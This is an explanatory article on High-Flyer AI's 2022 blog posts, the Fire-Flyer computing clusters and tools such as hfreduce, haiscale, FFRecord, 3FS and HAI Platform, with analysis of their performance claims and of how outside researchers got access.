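# High-Flyer AI's technical blog and the Fire-Flyer training platform before DeepSeek

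## High-Flyer's AI arm, its computing clusters and its blog

High-Flyer (幻方, Huanfang) is a Chinese quantitative hedge fund based in Hangzhou. It uses computer models to choose its trades, and since 2016 it has relied more and more on neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data. Training these networks takes graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. To get enough of them, High-Flyer set up an AI company, High-Flyer AI (幻方AI), and built two computing clusters named Fire-Flyer (萤火, "firefly"). In 2022 its staff published posts on a Chinese-language blog that explained how to train models on the second cluster and invited outside researchers to apply for time on it. A year later the fund founded DeepSeek, whose language models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. The posts are among the few public records of High-Flyer's AI work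 before then.

### From hedge fund to AI company

High-Flyer dates its trading team to 2008 and its entry into asset management to 2015. On 21 October 2016 it first traded on a position generated by a deep-learning model. Until then, according to the company history on its website, it had mainly used linear models and older machine-learning methods, running on ordinary processors (CPUs). By the end of 2017 almost all its strategies used AI. It then ran short of computing power because a single machine could no longer train the more complex models and demand for training kept growing.

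The fund responded by registering a separate company, Hangzhou High-Flyer AI Fundamental Research, to work on AI algorithms and their basic applications. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with the fund's founder Liang Wenfeng for the Chinese outlet Waves, dates the registration to 2019. By 2021 High-Flyer managed about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion). Most of that would have been clients' money, so it only roughly indicates what the firm could spend on computers.

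In April 2023 High-Flyer announced on its WeChat account that it would create an independent research group to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks. It named the group DeepSeek in May, and the group became a company in July. Liang told 于 that hiring had begun at the end of 2022 and that High-Flyer would lend some of its staff at first. Liang leads DeepSeek and controls High-Flyer. Baptista reported for Reuters that he held 55% of the fund and 99% of its voting rights.

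### The two clusters

A cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast network so that they can work together on one job. Each server is called a *node*, and each node in Fire-Flyer 2 has eight GPUs. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a technical paper from DeepSeek, describes that machine most fully. The main accounts of the clusters' size, date and cost compare as follows.

| Account | Fire-Flyer 1 | Fire-Flyer 2 |
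|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer | 500 GPUs, then 1,100; about 200 million yuan; retired after 18 months | 1 billion yuan; capacity later doubled |
| 于 | 1,100 GPUs; about 200 million yuan | about 10,000 Nvidia A100s; 1 billion yuan |
| Baptista | 1,100 Nvidia A100s; 200 million yuan; running in 2020 | about 10,000 A100s; 1 billion yuan; complete in 2021 |
| An and colleagues | no figures | 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 nodes; construction in 2021 |

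The accounts agree on the cost and mostly on the GPU totals, but differ on which chips the first cluster used. Baptista says both clusters used only A100s, but High-Flyer does not name the chip in Fire-Flyer 1, and Nvidia only launched the A100 in May 2020. If the first 500 GPUs date from 2019, when High-Flyer founded the AI company, they must have been an older model. Liang recalled having 1,000 cards in 2019, which may include cards outside the cluster.

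It is unclear when Fire-Flyer 2 reached 10,000 GPUs. High-Flyer describes a first phase and then an expansion, in which it linked several 800-port switches and doubled the machine's capacity. This is consistent with the layout An and colleagues describe, which has two zones, each an 800-port network with about 600 GPU nodes, or some 4,800 GPUs. For 2022, High-Flyer reports 56.74 million GPU hours at an average occupancy of at least 96%, which works out to an average of roughly 6,700 GPUs. So the machine probably opened with about 5,000 GPUs in 2021 and gained the rest during 2022. Baptista writes that High-Flyer had both clusters running long before Washington banned A100 exports to China in September 2022. The second half of Fire-Flyer 2 may have started running closer to the ban, though High-Flyer could have bought the cards well before it installed them.

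This also makes the price per GPU uncertain. High-Flyer reports the billion yuan for the original build and gives no separate cost for the expansion. If the sum covered all 10,000 GPUs, the cost comes to 100,000 yuan per GPU, or about twice that if it covered only the first phase.

High-Flyer counted 1.35 million tasks on the cluster in 2022, which works out to an average of about 42 GPU hours per task, or one node for a little over five hours. A few may have been very large training runs, but most must have been small.

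The hardware suits that pattern. Nvidia sold a ready-made eight-GPU server, the DGX-A100, with fast direct links, called NVLink, between its GPUs. High-Flyer instead bought its A100s as plug-in cards that use the standard PCIe connection. An and colleagues explain that PCIe cards were enough because popular models of the time, such as the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT, had fewer than a billion parameters and needed relatively little memory. They left room in the design for NVLink bridges, which they added once large language models arrived.

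An and colleagues found that a PCIe card reaches about 83% of the DGX's speed at matrix multiplication, and that a node costs 60% as much. With the network included, they estimate that the whole cluster costs about half as much as a DGX equivalent. The 83% may overstate the cards' overall performance, because matrix multiplication happens inside a single GPU and the weak point of PCIe cards is the traffic between them. An and colleagues acknowledge that the cheaper hardware required more work on software, which is the subject of much of the blog.

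### Why training on many GPUs is hard

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program feeds the network a batch of samples, measures the error in its output, and calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Together, those values are the *gradient*. Another program, the optimizer, then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that should lower the error, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

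The simplest way to share this work is *data parallelism*: every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different samples. Each GPU usually has its own process, and each process has a number, its *rank*, counting from 0. (In parts of hfai, High-Flyer's software suite for the cluster, a rank refers to a whole node.) After a step with N GPUs there are N different gradients, and the copies will drift apart unless all of them apply the same average:

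g = (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_N₋₁) / N

*Allreduce* adds up the gradients from all the GPUs and returns the total to each one. Engineers at Facebook (2021) break it into two phases. Suppose four GPUs each cut their gradient into four blocks. In the first phase, reduce-scatter, the first GPU adds up the first block from every GPU, the second GPU does the same for the second block, and so on. In the second phase, all-gather, each GPU sends its finished block to the others. No GPU has to do the whole sum, but a lot of data moves. For a model with a billion parameters and two bytes per gradient value, each GPU in a large job sends close to 4 gigabytes at every step, and it sits idle during the transfer unless the software can overlap this with other work. High-Flyer wrote its own allreduce tool, hfreduce, which does the additions on CPUs.

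Data parallelism does not reduce the memory each GPU needs, since every GPU still holds the entire model. During training, a GPU has to store the parameters, the gradient and the optimizer's state. With a common set-up (16-bit arithmetic and the Adam optimizer), these take about 16 bytes per parameter, so an A100 with 40 gigabytes is full at 2.5 billion parameters, before storing any intermediate results. An and colleagues put the memory needs of GPT-3 and PaLM, large language models from 2020 and 2022, at close to a terabyte. Models of that size have to be divided among GPUs, and High-Flyer's library haiscale offers several ways to do this.

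Training samples also have to arrive on time. Training programs usually read them in random order, and an image collection may consist of millions of small files, which is about the worst case for ordinary storage. High-Flyer addressed this with a file format, FFRecord, that packs many samples into a few large files, and with its own file system, 3FS. Efficient loading mattered more on Fire-Flyer 2 than on a DGX cluster because training data and gradients shared a single 200-gigabit network card on each node, where the DGX has nine cards.

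Finally, training a big model can take weeks, and a job may be interrupted before it finishes. An and colleagues describe hardware failures and *stragglers* (machines that run slower than the rest) as common. Since every GPU must wait for the others in allreduce, one bad card can hold up hundreds. The scheduler on Fire-Flyer 2 also interrupted jobs on purpose so that users could take turns. To resume, a job needs a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model and the optimizer's state. 小杞 (2022) pointed out in *hfai.checkpoint* that a large model takes a long time to write to storage, and the GPUs do nothing useful meanwhile. The hfai tool therefore has each rank write only its own share of the parameters and optimizer state, with rank 0 adding the remaining information.

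### The blog

The posts are in Chinese, apart from an English notice about reuse at the foot of the page. Some are credited to the company and several to 小杞 (Xiao Qi), which looks like a nickname. Pen names seem to have been common at High-Flyer. The company history attributes a personal gift of 138 million yuan to an employee identified only as "Pingfan Xiaozhu", roughly "ordinary little pig". It is therefore hard to tell how many people wrote the blog, or which of them later moved to DeepSeek. The 2024 paper, by contrast, lists 52 authors by their full names, including Liang.

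Much of the blog announces software tools and explains what they do, how fast they are and how to install them. Other posts are tutorials with sample code or write-ups of models that High-Flyer AI trained. The tone can be playful. One tutorial series borrows terms from martial-arts novels. It calls its lessons 心法, the inner teachings of a fighting school, and describes the tool that copies a user's software environment to the cluster as a "shadow clone technique".

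Posts with a firm date include these:

- 26 April 2022: High-Flyer's *开始使用 hfai* (2022) ("Getting started with hfai"), a short introduction for new users.
- 23 May 2022: the checkpoint post by 小杞.
- 3 November 2022: a tutorial by 小杞, in *在 MM 系列框架上使用 FFRecord* ("Using FFRecord with the MM frameworks"), on reading packed data from a family of open-source computer-vision toolkits.
- 17 November 2022: High-Flyer's *hfai.pl*, on a version of PyTorch Lightning, a library that shortens training code, adapted to the cluster.
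- 6 December 2022: the announcement of the parallel training library by 小杞 (2022), in *haiscale*.
- 16 December 2022: High-Flyer's *hfai 心法总章* (2022), the closing chapter of the martial-arts series and an overview of the main hfai commands.

The April post cites by title separate articles on hfreduce, FFRecord and hfai.nn (a set of faster building blocks for neural networks), so those articles had presumably been published by then. The tools could be much older than the articles. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek brings disruption to AI-optimized parallel file systems*, DeepSeek has used 3FS since at least 2019. DeepSeek did not exist in 2019, so High-Flyer must have been using it then.

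Four of the six dated posts fall within about six weeks at the end of 2022. High-Flyer was already building tools for splitting up large models when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The haiscale announcement came six days later, but 小杞 presented the library as the product of years of work on parallel training, and such a library takes more than a week to write and test.

The reuse notice lets anyone reprint, excerpt or quote the posts if they credit the author without implying that High-Flyer endorses them, do not use the text commercially, and do not share modified versions. These terms are close to a standard Creative Commons licence (attribution, non-commercial, no derivatives), though High-Flyer used its own wording.

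### Who produced the record

Besides the blog, High-Flyer published technical documentation and code. The manual page *hfai.distributed* lists communication functions, most of them modelled on those in PyTorch, the standard open-source training library. One function exists only to tune Nvidia's communication software for Fire-Flyer 2. High-Flyer AI has 31 public repositories on GitHub, including FFRecord, the scheduler HAI Platform, a collection of models for hfai, an image generator called CLIP-GEN, and OpenCastKit, which reimplements two weather-forecasting models. The 2024 paper was produced by DeepSeek and describes the 2021 cluster as DeepSeek's own.

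The outside accounts also rely on High-Flyer for information. 于 drew on Liang's answers. Baptista used High-Flyer's websites and WeChat posts, along with Chinese corporate records for the shareholdings, so where the Reuters figures for the clusters match the company's, they don't independently confirm them. The closest thing to an independent check is a count that 于 cites from another Chinese outlet, Caijing Eleven, which put the number of companies in China with over 10,000 GPUs at no more than five, including High-Flyer.

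## What the engineering posts say about training large models

### Storage: FFRecord and 3FS

Each training step on Fire-Flyer 2 began with a read from storage. FFRecord packs the samples into large files. Each file starts with an index that lists the number of samples, a checksum for every sample, and the offset (position in the file) where each one begins. The samples follow one after another. To fetch sample 7,000, a program looks up its offset, reads from there to the next offset, and recalculates the checksum to see whether the data arrived intact.

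TFRecord, the format of Google's TensorFlow library, also packs samples into large files. 小杞 explains that FFRecord, unlike TFRecord, supports random reads and can fetch a whole batch together. A program has to read a TFRecord file from front to back, so it can only shuffle the samples it holds in memory.

Researchers whose code expected ordinary files needed some help to switch. The MM computer-vision toolkits, for instance, read files deep inside the framework. 小杞 shows users how to pack a whole folder with one command, using COCO, a standard set of photographs with labelled objects, as an example. Users then import High-Flyer's replacement for the toolkit's file reader and edit the configuration to use it.

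Underneath FFRecord was the file system, 3FS. Operating systems normally keep recently read data in memory so that it can be reused quickly. This rarely helps in training unless the data set fits in memory, because a program draws samples at random and usually needs each one only once per pass. By the time a sample is needed again, newer data has replaced it. 3FS therefore does almost no read caching and uses direct I/O, which bypasses the operating system's cache and leaves that memory free for other work. Tom's Hardware suggests a second reason, that repeated reads in the same order might teach a language model false associations. This seems mistaken, since a cache doesn't change the order in which a program reads data.

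3FS cuts files into chunks and keeps copies of each chunk on a chain of solid-state drives. A write has to pass through every drive in the chain, but any of them can serve a read. This suits training, which reads far more than it writes. In their slide presentation *Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)*, Yang and Li warn that writes may be much slower than in other systems. They also show that in a simple arrangement of six drives, losing one could raise the load on two others by 50%. 3FS spreads the copies so that the five remaining drives each take on 20% more.

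When many storage servers send data to one node at once, they can overwhelm its single network card. A 3FS server therefore reads the data from its drive, then waits for the node's permission to send it. This delays each read, but An and colleagues found it necessary for sustained high throughput. They also gave storage traffic and gradient traffic separate lanes on the shared network.

DeepSeek released 3FS as open source in February 2025. Engineers at other companies soon examined the code, including a team at Ant Group. Its analysis, AntData's *Design and Analysis of 3FS*, describes how programs can reach the files through either an ordinary mounted folder or a native client. In a read test DeepSeek published with the release, 180 storage servers delivered 6.6 TiB/s. Tom's Hardware gives both 7.3 and 6.6 TB/s, probably the same result in different units, since a TiB is about 10% larger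 than a TB. It also reports that training jobs were reading another 1.4 TB/s in the background.

Yang and Li put the test result at 75% of the ideal, but they seem to have mixed the same two units. Each server has two 200-gigabit cards, so 180 servers can send at most 9 TB/s, and 7.3 TB/s is 81% of that. The network was nearly full when background traffic is included.

For comparison, Tom's Hardware cites a record of 1.1 TB/s for Ceph, a widely used open-source storage system, on 68 servers with two 100-gigabit network cards each. Most of the gap comes from hardware, because 3FS had more than twice as many servers and its cards were twice as fast. Ceph reached about 65% of its network cards' capacity. 3FS reached a higher percentage, but its lead on this measure is much smaller than its lead in total throughput.

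I/O tests by outsiders have been far smaller. *基于eRDMA实测DeepSeek开源的3FS* ("Testing DeepSeek's open-source 3FS over eRDMA") describes running the unmodified code on Alibaba Cloud just after the release. The test used five storage servers and five clients, and every machine reached its network limit of 100 gigabits per second, for a total of about 63 GB/s, less than 1% of DeepSeek's figure. This confirms that outsiders can run 3FS at full network speed, but it doesn't show how the system behaves with 180 servers. A later post on besthub.dev, about using 3FS to store language models' working memory while they answer users, reports that tuning raised the rate of very small random reads by 150%. FFRecord's batches would have made such reads less common in training.

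### Layers that store less

In the forward pass, the samples go through the network's layers, and PyTorch keeps many of the intermediate results because the backward pass needs them to calculate the gradient. The *hfai.nn* manual page lists High-Flyer's faster replacements for common PyTorch layers, which a user can swap in with one line of code. Several of them mainly save memory.

ReLU, for example, is a function that sets negative values to zero. The backward pass only has to know which values were positive, so hfai stores one bit for each. Softmax, which turns scores x into probabilities y, allows a different saving. If g is the gradient with respect to y, the gradient with respect to x is

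∂L/∂xᵢ = yᵢ (gᵢ − Σⱼ gⱼyⱼ)

The formula contains y but not the input x, so the program can discard x. High-Flyer estimates that this uses half the memory that PyTorch used for the same layer.

Not all of these layers were ready for large models. LayerNorm, which rescales values and appears throughout GPT-style networks, accepted only 32-bit numbers "for now", according to an error message in High-Flyer's *Source code for hfai.nn.modules.hf_norm*. Developers usually train large models mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, so they would have had to convert this layer's inputs to 32-bit, doubling the memory those inputs took up.

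### Adding gradients on the CPU

After the backward pass, the GPUs have to combine their gradients. An and colleagues describe how hfreduce does it:

1. Each of the eight GPUs in a node copies its gradient to the node's main memory.
2. The CPUs add the eight gradients together, which leaves one sum per node.
3. The nodes exchange their sums over the network. hfreduce arranges them in two binary trees, each of which handles part of the data. Sums travel up a tree, with every node adding its own, and the total travels back down.
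4. The CPUs return the total to the GPUs.

hfreduce cuts the gradient into chunks, so one chunk can be on the network while the CPUs are still adding up the next.

The detour through the CPU makes sense because the GPUs are connected by PCIe. NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, can pass data around a ring of GPUs. With n GPUs, An and colleagues count 2n − 1 transfers for each unit of data, each leaving one GPU and entering another, so each GPU's PCIe link carries (2n − 1)/n units, or almost two, in each direction. With hfreduce, the data leaves each GPU once and comes back once. The GPU's copying hardware handles both transfers, whereas NCCL takes up some of the cores that would otherwise be training the model. In a DGX server, NVLink carries the traffic between GPUs, so going through the CPU would help much less.

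An and colleagues, DeepSeek staff testing their own company's tool, compared hfreduce with NCCL on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, using 186 MiB of data. hfreduce ran at 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s and NCCL at 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s. As a rough illustration, a model with a billion parameters has a 2-gigabyte gradient at 16 bits, which would take about 0.25 seconds at hfreduce's best speed and 0.42 seconds at NCCL's. At their worst speeds, it would take 0.32 and 1.25 seconds.

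Some of that lead is due to a weakness in these servers' AMD processors, which lacked a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and the network card. An and colleagues traced NCCL's poor performance to this after consulting engineers at AMD and Nvidia. The result is good evidence that High-Flyer needed hfreduce on Fire-Flyer 2, but weak evidence of how hfreduce would perform on other servers.

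hfreduce has a bottleneck of its own in main memory. Every byte of gradient causes 24 bytes of reads and writes there, and with 320 GB/s of usable memory speed this limits hfreduce to 13.3 GB/s. In practice it only just passed 8, mainly because two of the eight GPUs share a port to the CPU. The NVLink bridges that DeepSeek later fitted between pairs of cards raised the speed above 10 GB/s, since each pair could add its gradients before sending them on. They also broke down a lot: NVLink faults made up 43% of the GPU errors that An and colleagues logged over a year.

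### haiscale: copies, shares and offloading

haiscale is the library through which PyTorch users got hfreduce and the tools for dividing a model. Its data-parallel tool works almost exactly like PyTorch's, as High-Flyer's *haiscale.ddp* explains, so users had little code to change. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, which means the last layers' gradients are ready while the GPU is still working on the earlier ones. haiscale starts adding them up immediately. Users can also run several backward passes, let the gradients accumulate on each GPU, and only combine them after the last pass.

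Like haiscale, PyTorch's own tool overlaps communication with computation, so any advantage has to come mostly from hfreduce. An and colleagues found that haiscale trained VGG16, an image classifier, in half the time PyTorch needed with NCCL. It kept nearly 88% of the ideal speed when going from 32 to 512 GPUs. VGG16 is a favorable test for haiscale because it has about 138 million parameters, a lot for an image model of its kind, and so produces a large gradient to move.

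Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) is for models that don't fit on one GPU. With n GPUs, each permanently stores 1/n of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. Before a GPU computes a group of layers, it collects the missing parameters from the others, then discards them afterwards and collects them again for the backward pass. The GPUs then sum the gradients, with each keeping only its own share of the total and using it to update its share of the parameters.

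With FSDP, a model with 2.5 billion parameters, enough to fill a single A100, takes only 2.5 gigabytes on each of 16 A100s, plus room for the layers in use and the intermediate results. FSDP transfers about 1.5 times as much data as allreduce alone, because it adds a second all-gather to allreduce's two phases. On nodes with a single network card, it matters a great deal how well the software overlaps these transfers with computation. An and colleagues credit haiscale's version with better overlap and less wasted memory.

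CPU offload moves intermediate results, which FSDP doesn't divide up, out of GPU memory. haiscale copies some of them to main memory during the forward pass and brings them back for the backward pass, while the GPU keeps computing. The user sets an *offload ratio*, which is 0.1 in 小杞's example. At 1, all the saved results move. A Fire-Flyer node has 512 gigabytes of main memory, or 64 per GPU, so there was room for offloaded results. But offloading uses the same PCIe links and main memory as hfreduce, so a high ratio could well slow both down.

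### Pipelines, and an example with 16 GPUs

Pipeline parallelism cuts the model by layers. The first GPU runs the first few layers on a microbatch, passes the result to the second GPU and starts on the next microbatch. haiscale offers three schedules:

- **GPipe** finishes the forward pass for every microbatch before it starts any backward pass.
- **PipeDream** alternates forward and backward passes once the pipeline is full. 小杞 uses the name for what engineers call non-interleaved 1F1B ("one forward, one backward").
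- **Interleaved1F1B** alternates in the same way but gives each GPU several smaller, separate pieces of the model.

小杞 demonstrates how to combine pipelines with data parallelism on 16 GPUs. haiscale divides the GPUs into two groups of eight, and each group holds a complete copy of the model, split into eight stages. The groups work on different samples. After the backward pass, each GPU combines its gradient with that of the GPU holding the same stage in the other group. The sample code splits each group's batch into 64 microbatches.

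The number of microbatches decides how long the GPUs sit idle. Suppose there are p stages that take equally long, and m microbatches. Every GPU has m slots of work, but the last one can't start until the first microbatch has passed through the p − 1 stages before it. The whole run therefore takes m + p − 1 slots, and the idle share is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

The backward pass has the same delay in reverse, so the idle share stays the same. With 8 stages and 64 microbatches, it is 7/71, or about 10%. With 8 microbatches, it would be 7/15, or about 47%. This calculation is illustrative because it ignores communication and assumes the stages are exactly equal, which real stages never are. It still shows why the example uses so many microbatches, which require a batch of at least 64 samples per group, or 128 in all.

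GPipe and PipeDream have the same idle share under this formula, but with 64 microbatches GPipe needs more memory. It keeps the intermediate results of all 64 until the backward passes begin, while PipeDream never has more than eight in progress on any GPU. Interleaving reduces the idle time by giving each GPU several pieces of the model. With two pieces per GPU, the first microbatch reaches the last GPU in half the time and the idle share falls to 7/135, or about 5%, but the number of transfers between GPUs roughly doubles.

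小杞 recommends PipeDream for medium-sized models such as GPT-2 Medium, where it was faster and used less memory than the other two methods. The post recommends Interleaved1F1B for very large models such as GPT-3, which users can cut into finer and more even pieces. Dividing GPT-3's 96 layers into 16 pieces puts six layers in each, while GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers would come to one and a half per piece.

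### What the measurements cover

The haiscale announcement includes a chart for GPT-2 Medium in which all three kinds of parallelism clearly beat PyTorch's own tools, but 小杞 gives no figures in the text. The paper by An and colleagues reports that, for FSDP on the same model, haiscale cut training time by nearly half compared with PyTorch and kept 95% of the ideal speed when going from 16 to 128 GPUs. PyTorch had only added its own FSDP in March 2022, so that tool was still very new at the time of the post. GPT-2 Medium also has only about 350 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, they take less than 6 gigabytes, so the model fits easily on one A100 and doesn't need FSDP or a pipeline. The test therefore measures the overhead of these methods but doesn't show that they could train a model that needed them.

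Better evidence on that comes from later runs, after DeepSeek had added the NVLink bridges. An and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, with four pipeline stages. Going from 64 to 512 GPUs cut the time per step from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. They report this as 91% of the ideal speed-up, but eight times as many GPUs made training only 6.6 times as fast, which is 82%. (Their figures for another model, DeepSeekMoE-16B, match their timings, at 93% on 320 GPUs and 76% on 640.) Pipeline idling could explain part of the loss. The batch stayed at 4,096 samples, so each pipeline had 256 to process on 64 GPUs and only 32 on 512. If every microbatch was a single sample, the share of time spent idle rose from about 1% to 9%.

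Even 82% is respectable, because the 512 GPUs still averaged about 130 trillion operations per second each, or 42% of the A100's rated peak. This figure uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word).

An and colleagues also estimate that the design needs 40% less energy than a DGX cluster, based on 2,500 watts per node against 4,200. Cheaper servers account for about two thirds of the saving that halves the cost, and the network accounts for the rest. It needs 122 switches, while An and colleagues assume 1,320 for the DGX cluster. A buyer could narrow the cost gap by connecting DGX servers with fewer switches. The claim of near-DGX performance rests on the matrix multiplication test, since the paper doesn't report how fast the same model trains on both kinds of machine.

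The version of haiscale described in the 2024 paper also had two features that 小杞's December 2022 announcement doesn't list. It could split a single layer across several GPUs (*tensor parallelism*), and it could place the separate "expert" parts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Tensor parallelism involves so much traffic that An and colleagues relied on the NVLink bridges to make it efficient.

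## What the user guides show about access for outside researchers

### The offer

High-Flyer had tuned its tools to Fire-Flyer 2, so outside researchers needed an account on the cluster to get the most out of them. In an April 2022 post, High-Flyer explained how to get one. Researchers applied and, once approved, received an account and an allocation of computing resources. They connected to the cluster's network through a VPN and logged in to a web console called Studio. The post included a short video tour and sample code for training ResNet.

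According to High-Flyer's *安装与设置* ("Installation and settings"), users requested accounts from an administrator through a link on WeChat and received their username and password by email.

Neither page covers who could apply, whether they had to pay, how much computing time they would get or when the offer would end. High-Flyer may have set out these terms in the WeChat articles that the pages link to. Otherwise there are only hints:

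- **Eligibility:** In December 2022 High-Flyer wrote of interest from fellow researchers and developers, so the offer probably wasn't limited to universities.
- **Price:** An approval step fits a grant of free time better than a sale, but that is only a guess.
- **Amount:** The manual page High-Flyer's *集群命令* ("Cluster commands") includes a command for viewing quotas. Limits therefore existed, but the page has no figures.
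- **End date:** High-Flyer was still publishing help for newcomers in mid-December 2022, so the offer was presumably open then. DeepSeek's own need for GPUs could have ended it in 2023.

### One job from start to finish

A researcher with a new account first installs hfai on their own computer. The light version is enough for submitting and managing jobs, and it runs on Linux, macOS or Windows Subsystem for Linux. The full version, which includes hfreduce and the other performance tools, runs only on Ubuntu 20.04.

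Researchers next upload their code with the hfai workspace tool, which links a folder on their computer to one on the cluster. According to High-Flyer's *UGC 命令*, the manual page for these commands, the tool compares checksums to find files that differ from the cluster's copies, then sends those files to a cloud storage service in 100 MB pieces. The cluster then downloads them from there. Users can compare file sizes instead of checksums, which is faster but can miss a change.

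The photographs, packed as FFRecord files, go through a separate tool, hfai datasets, for uploading and managing large amounts of training data.

The program also needs the right versions of Python and its libraries, and haienv sets these up on the cluster. By default it builds on the Python installation already in use. High-Flyer warns that this is very likely to cause version conflicts, and provides an option to start from a clean installation.

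For projects that need more than Python libraries, researchers can build an *image*, a packaged copy of a complete software set-up. High-Flyer presents this in the martial-arts series as the last trick to try. The image file must already be in the cluster's shared storage before it can be loaded, and High-Flyer includes a note telling "external users" to upload theirs first. The note shows that High-Flyer had outside users in mind when it wrote the manual.

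The researcher submits the training script with `hfai python` and chooses how many nodes to use. While the job runs, they can measure how heavily it uses the GPUs. When it ends, they download the trained model through the workspace tool.

Other parts of the manual seem to be meant for staff. One command tests whether a node is healthy, and users can supply their own test program. If the test fails, the platform removes the node from the cluster, and High-Flyer asks users to be careful with the command. Unless High-Flyer blocked guests from using it, a guest with a faulty test could have removed working nodes from the cluster.

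### Taking turns

On many shared clusters, a job waits in a queue and then keeps its GPUs until it finishes, so a run of two weeks holds up everyone behind it. HAI Platform, the scheduler on Fire-Flyer 2, instead gives each job slices of time. It interrupts jobs according to demand and how busy the cluster is, and restarts them later. An and colleagues list what a job has to do:

1. Receive the interruption signal.
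2. Save a checkpoint.
3. Tell the cluster that it is ready to stop.
4. Load the checkpoint when it restarts, and carry on.

The scheduler labels nodes by hardware type and network zone and assigns them whole, so a researcher who needs only one GPU occupies eight. An and colleagues describe this as a way to encourage parallel training, and they say it helps the cluster reach 99% utilization. That figure probably counts every GPU in an assigned node as busy. If so, it shows that few nodes were unassigned but doesn't measure how much work the GPUs were doing.

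Time-sharing also requires users to write code that saves their program's progress, because the scheduler can't do it for them. In the November 2022 post on PyTorch Lightning, signed "Freja", High-Flyer gives sample code in which one process checks for the signal after every training step. Once the signal comes, the job has at most five seconds to finish saving before the platform forces it to stop. A script that ignored the signal would lose everything since its last checkpoint, and one that never saved would start from scratch after each interruption. The post doesn't give the length of a time slice.

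### Saving within five seconds

Five seconds is plenty for a small model but tight for a large one. If M nodes each write w gigabytes per second, a checkpoint of S gigabytes takes

t = S / (M × w)

A model with 13 billion parameters has a checkpoint of 156 gigabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter (the parameter and two Adam optimizer values, each 32 bits). An and colleagues report that DeepSeek's later checkpoint software wrote more than 10 GiB/s per node. At 10 GiB/s, a single node would take almost 15 seconds and miss the deadline, while eight nodes sharing the work would take less than two. For a model with one billion parameters, even a single node would take only about one second. Speeds in 2022 may well have been lower, which would have made it more important to divide the work among nodes.

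hfai.checkpoint does this by having each GPU's process write its own share. To load the checkpoint, it reads all the shares and joins them back together. Since the result is the complete model, a job could in principle restart on a different number of GPUs. 小杞 charted tests on the cluster in which saving and loading took less and less time as the number of GPUs grew.

Two functions handle the interruptions. Users call init before training starts. It loads the last checkpoint and returns the epoch (a full pass through the data) and step at which the job stopped. init also adds a function to the model, try_save, which users call after each step so that the job can save its state before an interruption.

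The sample code in 小杞's post has a mistake that would be easy to copy. After a restart, the loop skips the steps before the saved one, which is right for the interrupted epoch. But it never resets the saved step number, so after an interruption at step 500, every later epoch would silently leave out its first 500 steps.

GPUs can fail without warning, so users also had to save their progress at regular intervals. The software described by An and colleagues did this automatically, typically every five minutes. It first copied the data to main memory so that training could continue while the data was being saved.

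### Counting nodes or processes

Researchers who brought existing PyTorch code to the cluster could run into a problem with numbering. Both hfai and PyTorch use the names *world_size* and *rank*, but in hfai they count nodes and in PyTorch they count processes, one per GPU. If each node has x GPUs, High-Flyer gives the PyTorch rank of GPU k on node n as

rank = n × x + k

The numbers below are for GPU 5 on node 3 of a 12-node job, the size High-Flyer used for its weather project OpenCastKit. All ranks are numbered from zero.

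| Name | In hfai | In PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| world_size | 12 nodes | 12 × 8 = 96 processes |
| rank | node 3 | process 3 × 8 + 5 = 29 |
| local_rank | GPU 5 | GPU 5 |

Code that passed hfai's numbers straight to PyTorch would start 96 processes but configure PyTorch for 12. All eight processes on node 3 would also be numbered 3, and the job would probably fail or hang before training began.

Saving a checkpoint can cause a subtler error. PyTorch programs often let only the rank 0 process write the file, but under hfai's numbering all eight processes on the first node have rank 0, so they would all write to it at once. High-Flyer's sample code avoids this by also checking that the GPU number is 0.

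High-Flyer's documentation isn't consistent about what "rank" means. An example on the manual page for its communication functions uses the term for individual GPUs, as PyTorch does. The double check in the sample code is safe under either convention.

PyTorch Lightning starts the processes and runs the training loop, so users have no obvious place to convert the numbers or check for interruptions. The adapter, hfai.pl, provides ready-made components for both tasks. HFAIEnvironment converts the numbers, and ModelCheckpointHF saves the model at the step when the interruption signal arrives. The user's script looks for the saved file when it next starts. Other settings switch on hfreduce or tie each process to one part of the node's processors and memory to avoid slow transfers between parts.

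For someone who already used Lightning, this took about ten lines of changes. The post's short example of resuming a job uses an undefined variable, so they had to copy from the full example at the end, which has the correct name.

### Running the scheduler elsewhere

High-Flyer later released HAI Platform as open source, so other organizations could run the same scheduler on their own machines. The exact date is unclear. The software environment that comes with it has the label 202207, apparently for July 2022, and someone uploaded a copy to the Chinese download site CSDN on 4 February 2024. That copy includes the instruction file, High-Flyer's *HAI Platform*, which lists what an operator needs:

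- Storage that all the machines share, for code, logs and configuration files. High-Flyer suggests NFS, Ceph or Weka, so the platform doesn't depend on 3FS, which was not yet public.
- Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Every computing node has to belong to the Kubernetes cluster.
- Preferably a network with RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Operators without it can change a setting and go ahead.

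The operator then lists the users, shared folders and nodes in a configuration file. Some nodes go into a group for training and others into a group for Jupyter, a tool for writing and testing code in a browser. One command starts the platform, including the databases and the Studio console. Users submit jobs with almost the same command as on Fire-Flyer 2.

The licence is the LGPL, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. High-Flyer set stricter licence terms for its blog posts.

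Installing the platform is probably the easier part for a laboratory that already runs Kubernetes. Its researchers would still have to make their training scripts save and resume on demand, and they would need storage fast enough to write a checkpoint within the time limit. An ordinary NFS server might be too slow for a large model.

### Evidence of outside use

High-Flyer clearly prepared for outside researchers, but there is little evidence of how many used the platform. The company's December 2022 overview said that many researchers and developers had asked to try hfai. It gave no number, and some of those who asked may never have run a job. High-Flyer also had a reason to make its software sound popular.

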